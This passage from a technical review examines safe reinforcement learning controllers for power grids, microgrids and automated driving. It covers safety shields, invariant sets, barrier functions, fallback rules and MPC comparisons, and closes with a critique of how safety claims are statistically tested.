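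Training worked much better with the simulation check. On a 123-node network, a single controller restored load equal to 96.0% of the available power with the check and 91.9% without it. Five cooperating controllers also reached 96.0% with the check, but failed to learn a stable policy without it. On a network of 8,500 nodes, neither a single controller nor a group of ten learned successfully without the check. With it, the single controller restored 65% and the group restored 87%.

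It is unclear whether the check also protects the finished system. Vu and colleagues write in the method section that the trained controllers act on local information without the mask, but in the conclusion they write that the mask guarantees the limits in testing as well as training. If they remove the mask after training, its guarantee covers only training. Keeping it would require central software that sees every proposal, although avoiding central control was one reason for using separate controllers.

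The controllers also observe only the positions of their breakers, not how much power the solar panels are producing. In the smallest test, they connected 2,563 kilowatts of load to a supply of 2,600, leaving a margin of 37 kilowatts that must also cover losses in the wires. A cloud that cut solar output by 2% would remove 52 kilowatts and leave the network short of power.

### Why an approved action can still end in an overload

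A one-step check can approve an action that leaves no acceptable action later, as when a car holds its speed until it can no longer stop. The same can happen in Grid2Op, where equipment has a cooldown period after each switching action. Suppose a controller splits a substation and the predicted peak loading is 0.97, so the action passes. Ten minutes later, rising demand overloads the grid. The only remedy is to undo the split, but the mask blocks this until the cooldown ends.

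Malik acknowledges that one-step checks can miss overloads that build up gradually, and proposes simulating several steps. Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, already search through sequences of actions with a method based on AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go. They found that, besides RL, a reliable controller needed rules from grid experts, a simple binary reward and observations limited to line loads. Searching further ahead makes dead ends less likely, but covers only some of the possible sequences. A guarantee would require every action to leave the grid in an invariant safe set, and none of these switching studies computes one.

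The checks should also cover equipment failures. Malik's shield predicts the next step but doesn't check what would happen if another line then failed. Westerbeck and colleagues, who search with a genetic algorithm instead of RL, run a full N-1 analysis before operators see a proposal. One of their test grids has 752 outage cases. Their software first tests the 20 that looked worst in a faster approximate calculation, and drops the proposal early if it worsens the results. Loading the grid data, searching and checking together take less than 15 minutes, which suits planning for the next day but is too slow for a controller that acts every five minutes. Planning staff at two European operators are evaluating the software, and people still make the final decision.

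The simulator can also be wrong. If it predicts a loading of 0.98 and the flow turns out 3% higher, the real loading is about 1.01, above the line's limit. A stricter threshold helps with small errors. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies for Power Grid Operations*, by Marzari, Leofante and Marchesini, counts anything above 95% of a line's capacity as a violation. But in Grid2Op studies the simulator usually supplies both the prediction and the outcome, so the tests cannot reveal errors in its model of the lines.

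The 2006 blackout involved that kind of error. The line that failed had different protection settings at its two ends. E.ON Netz was working with a temporary limit of 2,550 amperes, but the neighbouring operator's equipment would disconnect the line at 2,100. A software check using E.ON's figure would have passed 2,200 amperes even if its power-flow calculation had been perfectly accurate.

A check on line loading can miss other dangers. The Danish researchers cite the official investigation of the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. Operators' efforts to calm poorly damped power swings appear to have contributed to a rapid rise in voltage, which disconnected generators across the peninsula. Westerbeck and colleagues leave short-circuit currents and dynamic stability to the operators because checking them for every proposal would take too long.

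A learned risk estimate adds another source of error. It is least reliable in situations unlike its training data, such as several simultaneous outages, when good decisions matter most. Picking the lowest estimates from tens of thousands of actions also tends to select those whose risk the network has underestimated. A safer design would use the network only to shortlist actions, then simulate each one. On the 36-substation grid, that would take 512 simulations instead of 66,978. Dogoulis and Cordy mention such screening only as an optional stage.

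## Safe sets for voltage, frequency and dispatch

Simulating every action works for line switching but not for battery power, generator output or voltage settings, which vary continuously. One battery has 61 possible settings between −3 and 3 kilowatts in steps of 0.1, and three batteries have about 227,000 combinations. The devices also share limits, because their total output has to match demand. Researchers therefore compute a region of safe set-points and keep the policy's output inside it.

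For a single battery, the region is a range of power levels. Suppose a 10 kilowatt-hour battery is 30% full and must not fall below 20%. It can use only 1 of its 3 stored kilowatt-hours, so it can deliver at most 1 kilowatt over the next hour, ignoring losses. If the policy's action is to discharge at 3 kilowatts, action projection changes it to the closest permitted value, 1 kilowatt. An action of 0.5 kilowatts is left unchanged.

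The cap depends on an accurate model of the battery. If ageing has cut the capacity to 8 kilowatt-hours and the software still assumes 10, discharging at 1 kilowatt for an hour takes the charge from 2.4 to 1.4 kilowatt-hours, or 17.5% of the true capacity. The cap then allows an action that breaks the limit.

A one-hour cap can also leave the system with no safe action. If a battery reaches its minimum charge just before the main grid fails, it has no usable energy left for the house. As in driving, the software therefore needs an invariant safe set.

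### A safe set for grid frequency

A sudden rise in consumption can pull the grid's frequency down within seconds. Batteries, solar panels and wind turbines connect through inverters, which can respond in almost any pattern, but in practice they mostly follow a simple linear rule. Tabas and Zhang (2021), in *Computationally Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power Systems*, trained a neural network to do better without leaving a safe set. Their model of the grid is linear:

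x′ = Ax + Bu + Ed

Here x lists the rotor angle and frequency deviation of every generator, u is the power from the controllable inverters, d is the disturbance from loads and uncontrolled renewables, and x′ is the state 0.05 seconds later. The disturbance may take any value within known bounds.

The first step is to find a robust invariant set S, a set of states within which some control can always keep the system, whatever the disturbance. In an illustrative grid, the only state variable is the frequency deviation x, which updates at each step as x′ = x + u + d and must stay between −0.1 and 0.1 hertz. The control u can shift the frequency by up to 0.05 hertz per step, and the disturbance d by up to 0.02. The range from −0.1 to 0.1 is then invariant, because the control can always outweigh the disturbance. If disturbances could reach 0.06, a long enough run of them in one direction would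 push the frequency out of any bounded range, so no invariant set would exist within the limits.

With three generators, the state has six dimensions and S is a many-sided shape. Tabas and Zhang compute S together with a linear controller, u = Kx, that keeps the state inside it, and choose the two to make S as large as possible.

The second step finds the safe actions for the current state, which are those that keep the next state in S under every permitted disturbance. In the small example, at a deviation of 0.08, the worst disturbance adds 0.02, so u must satisfy 0.08 + u + 0.02 ≤ 0.1 and can be at most 0. The equipment limit requires u to be at least −0.05, so the safe actions run from −0.05 to 0.

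In the third step, a formula converts the network's output v, whose entries lie between −1 and 1, into a safe action:

u = Kx + (‖v‖/γ(v)) × v

Here ‖v‖ is the largest absolute value among the entries of v, and γ(v) is the factor by which the safe set, measured from the point Kx, must be scaled for its edge to pass through v. With K = −0.25, the linear controller in the example would give −0.02, which is 0.02 below the upper edge of the safe set and 0.03 above the lower edge. An output of 0.5 moves the action halfway to the upper edge, to −0.01, and an output of −0.5 moves it halfway to the lower edge, to −0.035. Outputs of 1 and −1 move it all the way to the upper and lower edges.

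Projection would turn every request above 0 into 0, so the learner could not distinguish between those requests. The formula maps each network output to a different action and, like the ray mask of Stolz and colleagues, spreads the outputs over the whole safe set. It also avoids solving an optimisation problem at every step, and training can pass gradients through it.

The test grid had nine buses, three generators, three controllable inverters and three loads. Training lasted 200 episodes of five seconds each, and rotor angles had to stay within 0.1 radians of normal. The protected network kept them within this limit throughout training. A second network, trained with a penalty for violations, exceeded the limit at first but later stayed within it. In testing, it exceeded the limit again under disturbances that the protected network handled safely. Tabas and Zhang plot one such failure but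 give no failure rate.

The learned controller also had lower costs than the linear one, but the linear controller is a weak baseline because K was chosen for the size of the safe set, not for cost.

The guarantee holds as long as the disturbance bounds cover the difference between the true grid and the linear model. Engineers can widen those bounds to cover model errors, but the safe set then shrinks and may become empty. Losing a power line changes the matrix A itself, just when frequency control matters most, and Tabas and Zhang leave such changes to future work. Their simulation also appears to use the same linear equations as the safety calculation, so it does not test the effect of model errors.

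### Keeping enough charge to survive an outage

Dispatch, which sets the output of generators and batteries, is slower than frequency control. A microgrid normally buys its shortfall from the main grid, so the cheapest plan may leave its batteries nearly empty. *Contingency-constrained economic dispatch with safe reinforcement learning* (Eichelbeck, Markgraf and Althoff, 2022) added the requirement that the microgrid could keep running for an hour if it lost its connection to the main grid at any moment.

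Their software computes the necessary charge by backward reachability. It starts with the set of charge levels that keep every battery within its limits at the end of the imagined hour. It then steps back one minute and finds all charge levels within those limits from which the batteries could reach that set while covering the forecast demand. It repeats this calculation 60 times.

The test case was a house with solar panels and two batteries, each of which had to stay between 0.34 and 6.54 kilowatt-hours. Suppose consumption will exceed solar output by 2 kilowatts for the next hour. The batteries must end the hour with at least 0.68 kilowatt-hours between them, and they lose 2% when discharging, so they need 0.68 + 2/0.98, or about 2.7 kilowatt-hours, at the start. If the policy's action would leave them with only 2.5 kilowatt-hours, projection reduces the discharge, and the house buys more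 power from the grid.

The constraint can also limit charging. The model does not include a way to reduce solar output, so if that output will exceed consumption by 2 kilowatts, the batteries must keep about 2 kilowatt-hours of capacity free.

Eichelbeck and colleagues tested three controllers over 50 simulated days. The shortfall in the table is the largest gap between the computed minimum charge and the actual charge.

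| Controller | Largest shortfall (kWh) | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and used with the outage check | 0 | 107 |
| Trained with the check, used without it | 0.40 | 106 |
| Trained with a penalty instead | 0.67 | 100 |

Keeping the reserve raised costs by 7%. Only this ratio is meaningful, because the published average daily cost of about 123 is twice what the house could spend in euros with its grid connection and batteries at full power. The check took at most 0.23 seconds, and the controller acted once a minute.

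The policy trains without a model, but the check needs one that includes the batteries' limits and efficiency, and bounds on future consumption and solar output. Eichelbeck and colleagues point out that this model can be much simpler than the real system, provided it allows for everything the system might do. Their model leaves out line losses and voltage. If the house draws 3 kilowatts more than its panels supply, instead of the expected 2, a reserve meant to last an hour lasts only 40 minutes. The tests could not reveal such a failure, because they compared the charge with the computed minimum and included no reported run in which the house lost its connection.

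### Falling back on a simple rule

Many sites already have a crude control rule that works, and using it as a shield avoids the mathematics of backward reachability. Ceusters, Ramirez Camargo and colleagues (2022), at the engineering company ABB and the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, used such a rule in *Safe reinforcement learning for multi-energy management systems with known constraint functions*. They simulated a site with wind and solar power, a gas boiler, a heat pump, a combined heat and power unit, a heat store and a battery. The learned controller set their output every 15 minutes.

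SafeFallback first predicts whether the policy's action will meet the constraints. If not, it uses its fallback rule, which runs the combined heat and power unit first and covers any remaining demand with the boiler. The learner records both the action taken and the rejected action, which receives a penalty. GiveSafe has no fallback rule. It penalises the policy for a rejected action and has it choose another until one passes, with no limit on attempts.

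The site's electrical connection had unlimited capacity in the simulation, so only the heat balance needed checking. Heat production was allowed to differ from demand by up to 15%. In the table, a performance of 100% is the unprotected learner's score after training, and a higher score mainly means lower energy costs. The mismatch is the total difference between heat production and demand over a test week, as a share of demand. OptLayer is an earlier projection method.

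| Method | Performance before training | Performance after | Heat mismatch before | Heat mismatch after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 35.5% | 100% | 146% | 21.0% |
| OptLayer | 77.8% | 104.0% | 15.6% | 10.4% |
| SafeFallback | 94.6% | 102.9% | 7.0% | 10.1% |
| GiveSafe | 82.8% | 98.2% | 15.0% | 10.0% |

SafeFallback's main advantage is that it performs well from the start. The unprotected learner needed almost two and a half years of simulated operation to match it. After 15 simulated years of training, projection performed slightly better.

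Ceusters and colleagues describe both of their methods as giving hard guarantees, although a 15% tolerance is loose for that description. They acknowledge that the tolerance is high and say they chose it to save computing time. The weekly totals also cannot show whether every 15-minute step stayed within the limit.

The fallback rule alone is a more useful comparison. *An adaptive safety layer with hard constraints for safe reinforcement learning*, a follow-up by Ceusters, Putratama and colleagues (2023), reports that the rule scored 97.2% with a heat mismatch of 6.3%. Fifteen years of training improved on this rule, which is a few lines of code, by about 6%, but the heat mismatch rose to 10.1%. Part of the saving may therefore be heat that the site never supplied.

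Both methods need formulas that predict how much heat each device will produce. The 2022 study fitted these to past data. When cruder formulas replaced two of them, SafeFallback's initial mismatch rose from 7.0% to 7.6%. In the follow-up, the starting formulas were wrong by an average of 36 kilowatts for the heat pump and 40 for the heat store. Because producing less heat costs less, training pushed the controller to the limit of what the formulas allowed, where their errors matter most.

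To address this, the follow-up trained small neural networks to correct the formulas as operating data came in. This made the site cheaper to run, raising performance from 103.2% to 104.9%, but it did not make the site safer, as the heat mismatch went from 6.2% to 6.5%. The average decision time rose from 0.26 to about 1.9 seconds, which hardly matters when decisions are 15 minutes apart.

### A separate shield for each device

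Controlling a remote microgrid involves more constraints than a single heat balance. *Shielded Controller Units for RL with Operational Constraints Applied to Remote Microgrids* (Nekoei, Blondin-Massé and colleagues, 2025) models a village with a wind turbine, a 672 kilowatt-hour battery and two diesel-type generators. The battery must stay between 10% and 90% full, or above 5% in an emergency. Each generator needs three minutes to warm up and five to cool down, must run for at least 30 minutes, and may average no more than 70% of its rated output over 48 hours. Both generators must run at the same fraction of their capacity, and total supply must match demand.

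Each device has its own shielded controller unit, which handles only that device's rules, instead of one shield covering the whole system. Another unit coordinates the two generators, and a unit at the top balances the village's supply and demand. An engineer can therefore check the rules one unit at a time. Each unit contains a "digital twin", a simulation that it updates from sensor readings and uses to test commands.

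The policy chooses only the battery's power and whether to start or stop a generator. The hardest rule to enforce is the supply balance, because a stopped generator may be unavailable for eight minutes. If demand is 400 kilowatts and the wind drops during that time, the battery has to supply roughly 50 kilowatt-hours, or 7 to 8% of its capacity. At a charge of 11%, only 6% of its capacity is available above the emergency floor, so stopping the last running generator could black out the village.

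To catch such cases, the top unit simulates the next nine minutes before passing on a command. In the first simulation, the battery discharges at full power while demand rises and wind falls at the fastest rates on record. The second holds demand and wind constant but excludes emergency reserves. If either ends in a shortage, the unit substitutes the most similar command that passes both.

Nekoei and colleagues trained policies with soft actor-critic and tested them on 100 days spread over ten months. The policies broke no constraints and used 24% less fuel than a rule now in industrial use, with similar battery wear. Without the nine-minute check, policies trained with a penalty for shortages burned more fuel and still sometimes left the village short of power.

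The 24% saving is less impressive than it sounds, because the industrial rule always keeps one generator running, even when the wind could supply the whole village. In the model, a generator at its minimum output of 120 kilowatts burns 40 litres an hour, or 960 litres a day. Much of the saving may come from switching that generator off. The other baselines were also fixed rules, and none planned ahead using the 7.5-hour forecasts that the learned policy received.

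The units need accurate simulations of every device and a record of how quickly wind and demand can change. The nine-minute simulation would be invalid if a generator failed to start or a storm was worse than any on record. The tests probably included neither, because the training and test days appear to come from the same year of data. Past extremes are still a reasonable basis for a safety margin, which a village operator could easily widen.

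### Emergency control without a safe set

Emergencies leave less time for simulation. After a short circuit, the voltage may stay low because motors draw heavy currents. Operators then disconnect some consumers to restore it, which is called load shedding. Conventional relays at each substation shed load without coordinating and may disconnect more than necessary.

In *Barrier Function-based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Control of Power Systems*, Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) trained a policy to shed load on a standard 39-bus test grid. After a fault clears, voltages must return to 80% of their nominal value within 0.33 seconds, 90% within 0.5 seconds and 95% within 1.5 seconds. At each step, the policy can shed up to 20% of the load at each of three buses.

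Hegde and Bouroche's barrier function for cars restricted each action as the car drove. The one for load shedding is only a term in the training reward, which subtracts an amount proportional to

1/(V − limit)²

for each bus voltage V. The value is 100 when the voltage is 0.1 from the limit, 400 at 0.05 and 10,000 at 0.01, so training should steer the voltage away from the limit. The paper argues that the voltage will "almost surely" never cross it, because the reward would then go to minus infinity and training keeps the expected reward from doing so.

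The argument fails because squaring the difference between the voltage and the limit removes its sign. The barrier term gives the same penalty to a voltage 0.05 below the limit as to one 0.05 above it, and the penalty shrinks as the voltage falls further. The simulation also moves in discrete steps, so the voltage can jump across the limit without landing on it. At 0.33 seconds the limit itself jumps from 0.7 to 0.8, so a voltage of 0.75 becomes unacceptable while the barrier term stays at 400. The rest of the reward does penalise low voltage, but only by a finite amount.

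*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Grid Voltage Control* (2021), by the same team, compares this method with a Lagrangian one, whose multiplier doubles after any training round with a violation and halves after a round without one. The constraint accepts voltages up to 1.5 times nominal, which is a weakness because shedding too much load can push the voltage too high.

Both methods restored all four monitored voltages in time after a 0.15-second fault at one bus, while ordinary RL left three too low. That fault was one of the nine training scenarios, so the result is weak evidence about other faults. Vu and colleagues also report that the barrier version handles faults outside its training better than ordinary RL. Neither method needs a model while it runs, but training requires a detailed grid simulator. If the simulator is wrong, the policy learns the wrong response, and nothing checks its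 actions.

Kamal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer a proof about the finished controller in *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids*. Their method uses imitation learning rather than reinforcement learning. For many possible disturbances, an optimiser first calculates the smallest boost from a wind turbine that would keep the frequency above its limit. A neural network then learns to reproduce those answers from local measurements. Running the network takes far less computation than solving the optimisation problem each time.

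Training also has to satisfy a stability condition. It looks for a function

V(x) = xᵀPx

which is zero in normal operation and positive otherwise, and which falls at every step. If such a function exists, the grid returns to normal after a disturbance. The condition does not limit how far the frequency falls on the way back, so a grid can be stable and still drop below its limit.

In the simplified model that the proof covers, some simulated disturbances pushed the frequency slightly below the limit because the network had copied the optimiser imperfectly. Kamal and colleagues say that such brief dips would not usually trigger load shedding, and that designers can set a stricter limit. In a full nonlinear simulation of a microgrid with diesel generators and wind turbines, a power shortfall of 0.75 megawatts lowered the frequency to 59.35 hertz without the controller, but only to about 59.5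 hertz, the chosen limit, with it.

This is stronger evidence than the load-shedding studies provide, because the researchers built the controller on a simpler model and then tested it in a detailed simulation. It still does not guarantee that frequency will stay within a limit. The proof covers a linear model with four state variables and omits the filter the researchers later added to ignore small control signals. If the real microgrid differs too much from that model, the network's outputs may be wrong and the stability proof no longer applies.

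### Could model predictive control do the job alone?

A projection solves a small MPC problem. It uses a model to predict the next state and, among the actions that keep that state within limits, picks the one closest to the policy's output. If an engineer changes the objective to lowest cost and extends the prediction horizon, the same software no longer needs a policy. Anyone who proposes a learned controller with a model-based shield should therefore show that learning has a benefit over MPC alone.

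Eichelbeck, Markgraf and Althoff (2024) made the comparison directly in *CommonPower*, a software library for safe RL on grids. Each controller made hourly decisions for a house with solar panels and a battery, and had to minimise the electricity bill while keeping the battery within its limits. All controllers received perfect forecasts for the next 12 hours. Every learned policy had a shield during the tests, so none broke the limits. The table gives the cost over five separate weeks and the average number of times per week that the shield intervened, out of 168 decisions.

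| Controller | Cost (€) | Interventions per week |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal control | 18.55 | 0 |
| RL trained without a shield, fixed penalty for violations | 22.78 | 2.96 |
| RL trained with projection, no penalty | 24.50 | 2.32 |
| RL trained with projection, fixed penalty | 26.96 | 0.08 |
| RL trained with random replacement, no penalty | 27.05 | 0.40 |

The best learned policy cost 23% more than optimal control, but it often broke the battery limits during training, which would be unacceptable on real equipment. The best policy with a shield throughout cost 32% more than optimal control. Penalising interventions, as Krasowski and colleagues recommend, made the policy rely less on projection but also raised its costs. Nekoei and colleagues found the same in their microgrid, where policies with such a penalty kept generators running longer.

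Perfect forecasts favour optimal control, which plans around whatever forecast it receives. With real forecasts, a learner might pick up the typical errors and allow for them. Eichelbeck and colleagues cite a study in which RL beat ordinary MPC when forecasts were inaccurate. Ceusters and colleagues cite their own earlier work, in which RL beat a linear MPC, but that learner had only soft constraints. In the Ceusters group's 2022 tests, an unprotected learner still had a heat mismatch of 21% after training, so a lower bill does not show that a learner met the same heat demand.

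A better argument for learning is that a safety check can use a cruder model than cost minimisation needs. Checking that a battery stays above its minimum charge requires its capacity and current charge. Minimising its running cost also requires future prices, weather and consumption, and a model of battery wear. A learner can learn these from experience while a simple model enforces the limits. This argument is convincing in principle, but its strength depends on how much of the system the check must cover. The outage check already needs forecasts of load and solar output, and the microgrid units simulate every device, so in those cases most of the work of building an MPC is already done.

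Speed is a good reason to use a neural network for frequency control, where Tabas and Zhang's controller acts 20 times a second, but a poor one for dispatch, where a projection that takes a quarter of a second fits easily into a one-minute step. An MPC for a house or a small site would probably fit too. Kamal and colleagues also show that a fast network can be trained without RL, by copying an optimiser that runs beforehand.

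On this evidence, MPC is the better choice for a household battery that acts once an hour. The case for learning is stronger where control must be very fast, or where generator start-ups and battery wear make the optimisation hard. Nekoei and colleagues say that their microgrid is such a case, but they did not run an optimiser on it. None of these studies includes a fair test, which would give MPC and a shielded learner the same model, limits and imperfect forecasts.

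## How the safety claims are tested

Researchers judge masks, cost limits and verified fallbacks by a few measures. *Evaluating Scenario-based Decision-making for Interactive Autonomous Driving Using Rational Criteria* (Tian, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes collision frequency as the main measure of driving safety. Most driving studies also report the share of drives completed and the time taken. Grid studies count voltage and line-loading violations and record how long the controller keeps the grid running. A controller can score well on any of these measures and still be unsafe or too cautious to be useful.

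### What the usual measures can miss

A learned driver can keep its collision rate low by not merging. Suppose one driver merges in all 100 of its test drives, while another merges in 60 and waits at the end of the ramp in the other 40. If neither crashes, both have a collision rate of 0%. Tian and colleagues point out that waiting for a large gap is safer but lowers the capacity of the ramp. Studies should report unfinished drives separately, because an average merging time calculated only from completed merges leaves them out.

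Success rates can also combine several outcomes. In the merging study by Li and colleagues, a success also required a total cost below 0.5. In high-density traffic, dueling DQN failed on 13.0% of drives but crashed on 1.3%, so most of its failures had another cause, such as risky manoeuvres. Li and colleagues write that more than 40% of this method's costs were above 0.5. That figure cannot describe the same drives, because at least 87% of them succeeded at every density and so had costs below 0.5.

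Collision counts depend on whether researchers include crashes caused by other road users. Tian and colleagues cite data on 319 real rear-end crashes between human drivers and vehicles with automated driving systems. The human driver hit the automated vehicle in 252 of them (79%). A study that excludes crashes caused by others, as the Munich studies do, could therefore miss most rear-end crashes. The human driver may be legally at fault, but an automated vehicle that brakes sharply for no good reason makes such crashes more likely.

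A power-grid test may be so easy that a grid with no control passes it. In *PowerZooJax* (2026), a benchmark for RL on power systems, the grid had zero or nearly zero voltage violations on familiar data, both with no control and under every controller of batteries, solar panels and flexible loads. The methods differed only after the benchmark narrowed the permitted voltage range to 0.96–1.04 per unit. Voltage then left the range in 8.73 steps per episode with no control, 5.97 with a simple voltage rule and 4.91 with a version of PPO. Adding a Lagrangian cost limit to PPO raised the figure to 7.94, perhaps because that policy had already met the wider limits during training and had nothing to correct.

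A controller's measured improvement can also depend on whether the test looks at the number of violations or their size. *Physics-Informed Graph-Based Safe RL with Constraint-Specific Critics for Community Battery Coordination* (2026) reports both for a 69-bus network. Compared with the other methods, its controller reduced the size of voltage violations by 49 to 81% and their number by 29 to 58%.

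Some violation rates leave out the worst cases. *ML-OPF-Bench* (2026) compares neural networks that choose generator settings. On a 300-bus grid, the power-flow calculation converged for only 37.8% of one method's outputs and 3.3% of another's. A violation rate based only on those outputs would leave out every case where the software could not find a working state of the grid.

If a test stops after 200 steps, a controller that would fail at step 201 gets the same survival time as one that would run for a year. Averaging peak line loading across episodes can hide an overload. If the peak is 0.84 in nineteen episodes and reaches an overload of 1.10 in the twentieth, the average is still only 0.85.

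A shield can make an unsafe policy look safe. The 2020 lane-change policies from Munich, for example, crashed often without theirs. Testing with the shield off shows how much of the safety comes from the policy. *Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages* reports, by contrast, that a policy trained with a rule-based shield stayed safer after the shield was disabled. It kept a minimum headway of 1.69 seconds in a dangerous scenario, compared with 1.53 for a policy trained without the shield. A smaller network crashed in every test when trained without the shield and in none when trained with it.

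The number of interventions is hard to interpret on its own, since a low count may mean that the policy is good or that the shield misses danger. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, describe a learned driver that hands control to an expert when its estimate of danger passes a threshold. The estimate is

F = βc + (1 − β)σ

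where c is the predicted harm, σ is the prediction's uncertainty and β sets their relative weight. If the prediction is both wrong and confident, c and σ are low, the expert never takes over, and the intervention count looks excellent.

### What zero failures prove

Suppose a controller completes 300 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure probability is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% at p = 0.00994, so the trials rule out failure rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is 3/n.

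Several perfect scores in published tests look weaker by this rule. Malik's hierarchical controller survived all 20 line-outage episodes, which is consistent with a failure rate of up to 14%. The microgrid policies of Nekoei and colleagues broke no constraints in 100 days. If those days were independent and typical, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, or about 11 days with a violation each year.

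When failures occur in testing, an exact binomial interval gives the range of plausible failure rates. The table shows this interval for the 400 test drives that Li and colleagues ran at each traffic density.

| Controller and traffic | Collisions | Drives | 95% interval for the collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system, high density | 1 | 400 | 0.006–1.4% |
| Full system, medium density | 2 | 400 | 0.06–1.8% |
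| Full system, low density | 2 | 400 | 0.06–1.8% |
| Full system, all densities | 5 | 1,200 | 0.14–0.97% |
| Dueling DQN, high density | 5 | 400 | 0.4–2.9% |

(The paper's text once gives the medium-density rate as 0.05, but two collisions in 400 drives is 0.005.)

The two controllers' intervals in high-density traffic overlap widely. If both had the same true collision rate, six collisions would split five to one or more unevenly by chance about 22% of the time. The data do show, however, that the full system is far from ready for real roads. Even at the lowest rate in the combined interval, about one collision in 740 merges, someone who merges twice a day would crash about once a year.

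These calculations assume independent trials that resemble real use. Three hundred drives through the same ten recorded scenes provide much less evidence than one drive through each of 300 different scenes. The intervals also apply only to the tested policy. Retraining with a different random seed may produce a policy with a different collision rate.

### The distance problem

Serious crashes are so rare that road testing takes an impractical number of miles. There is roughly one death per 100 million miles driven on US roads. By the 3/n rule, showing that an automated car is no worse would take 300 million miles without a death. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need about 14 years to drive that far. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would require data on about 96 deaths, or nearly 10 billion miles of driving.

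Proving that automated vehicles match human drivers could take hundreds of millions of miles of driving, and sometimes hundreds of billions. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, by Feng, Sun and colleagues, cites a 2016 analysis by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock for this conclusion. Software updates make the problem worse, because miles driven by the old version are only weak evidence about the new one.

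Disengagements, in which a test driver takes over or the system gives up control, provide data much sooner. Feng and colleagues compare 2 disengagements per 100,000 miles for a leading automated car with 1.9 crashes per million miles for average US drivers. This is a poor comparison, since many disengagements would not have ended in a crash. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that critics consider the disengagement rate biased, but say it was arguably the only measure publicly available for different companies' cars.

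### Making rare crashes common

Accelerated testing makes dangerous situations more frequent, then corrects the result for their true frequency. The correction comes from a statistical method called importance sampling. Each test gets a weight

W = P(x)/q(x)

where P(x) is the probability of that sequence of events in normal traffic and q(x) is its probability in the test.

For example, suppose another vehicle cuts in during one of every 10,000 normal encounters, and the car crashes in 20% of those cut-ins. The true crash rate is 0.002%, and 10,000 ordinary tests would have only about a one in five chance of producing a crash. If the test makes another vehicle cut in during one of every ten encounters, 100 tests produce two crashes on average. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.1, or 0.001, so the estimate is 2 × 0.001/100, which is again 0.002%.

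Feng and colleagues used RL to decide when the surrounding vehicles should do something dangerous. Ordinary RL failed because crashes were so rare that nearly all the training data was useless. Their "dense" version discards the moments when no crash is near and links the rest. When they trained surrounding vehicles simply to cause crashes, discarding those moments removed 99.3% of the time steps, and the dense version learned while ordinary RL made no progress.

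In a two-lane motorway simulation, the tested car crashed about once in 6 million normal drives of 400 metres. Feng and colleagues required an estimate within 30% of the true rate at 90% confidence, which takes about 30 crashes. Normal simulation needed 190 million drives to reach that precision, while the accelerated version needed 91,000.

The researchers also tested a real car, a Lincoln MKZ running the open-source driving software Autoware, on two test tracks with virtual vehicles around it. The estimates reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, instead of more than 20 million on each. The traffic was virtual, so these tests provide little evidence about how well the car's sensors detect real vehicles.

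The speed-up is real, but the method still estimates a crash rate in simulated traffic. If the traffic model never includes drivers running red lights, P(x) is zero for that event, and the estimate will exclude it however much the testing is accelerated. The method varies other vehicles' behaviour and the shape of the road, but Feng and colleagues leave weather and other conditions to future work.

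The Michigan group has since used dense learning to train cars as well as test them. University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026) reports that training on near misses as well as crashes improved a vehicle's safety performance by 90% in tests at Mcity, the university's test track. Near misses are about a thousand times more common than crashes in simulation, and they include examples of how to avoid a crash. The report gives no crash counts. If the 90% means that the crash rate fell from 1 in 1,000 tests to 1 in 10,000, confirming the new rate would take 30,000 ordinary tests without a crash.

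The same account describes a "seesaw problem", in which training a car to handle one danger brings back another side of the same problem later or creates a new one. This is a strong reason to repeat the full set of tests after every update, which accelerated testing makes more practical.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, combine something like a driving test with accelerated testing. An outside examiner, who does not need access to the software, first puts the car through set situations such as cut-ins, at several levels of difficulty, and then estimates its crash rate in accelerated traffic. The set situations include ordinary driving because a test made up only of extreme cases could miss the most common failures. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which over 90% of automated vehicles' crashes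 involved no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

### What the test environments leave out

Most studies of learned controllers use one of a few public datasets, simulators or test grids, each of which leaves out some of the conditions a real controller would face.

| Environment | What it provides | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| highD | Drone recordings of German motorway traffic | Drivers who react to the tested car; errors by the car's own sensors |
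| CommonRoad | Traffic scenarios in a shared format for comparing planners | Reactive drivers in most scenarios; sensor errors |
| highway-env | Simple simulated traffic that reacts by formula | Distracted or erratic drivers; sensor errors; detailed vehicle physics |
| CARLA | 3D towns with simulated cameras and laser scanners | The full range of human behaviour and sensor faults |
| Grid2Op | Grid operation in five-minute steps, with line outages | Fast voltage and frequency swings; wrong line data; late measurements |
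| IEEE test systems | Standard data on buses, lines and loads | Realistic forecasts, sensors and communication, unless researchers add them |

Recorded traffic can make driving look harder or easier than it is. Recorded drivers cannot react to the simulated car, so some simulated crashes would not happen on the road. But a drone also records vehicles that a lorry would hide from the car's sensors, which makes driving look easier. In Li and colleagues' highway-env tests, the surrounding vehicles followed the intelligent driver model, which calculates acceleration from speed and the gap ahead and does not account for distracted drivers.

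Even a short communication delay can matter. Suppose a report from a vehicle ahead arrives 0.3 seconds late, and the software assumes that the vehicle has held its reported speed of 20 metres per second since sending it. If the vehicle started braking when it sent the report, it will stop 6 metres short of where the software expects. Hegde and Bouroche's simulated radio links had no delay, so their tests could not include this error.

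Researchers can expose some gaps by changing the conditions after training. *VLM-SAFE* (2025) tested learned drivers with 50, 100 and 150 surrounding vehicles, and performance consistently fell as traffic got denser. *ML-OPF-Bench* raised electricity demand on a 118-bus grid beyond the range used in training. Several networks had been trained with a penalty for breaking physical limits, but their violations were about as large as those of a plain network. Only two of the methods tested kept violations low.

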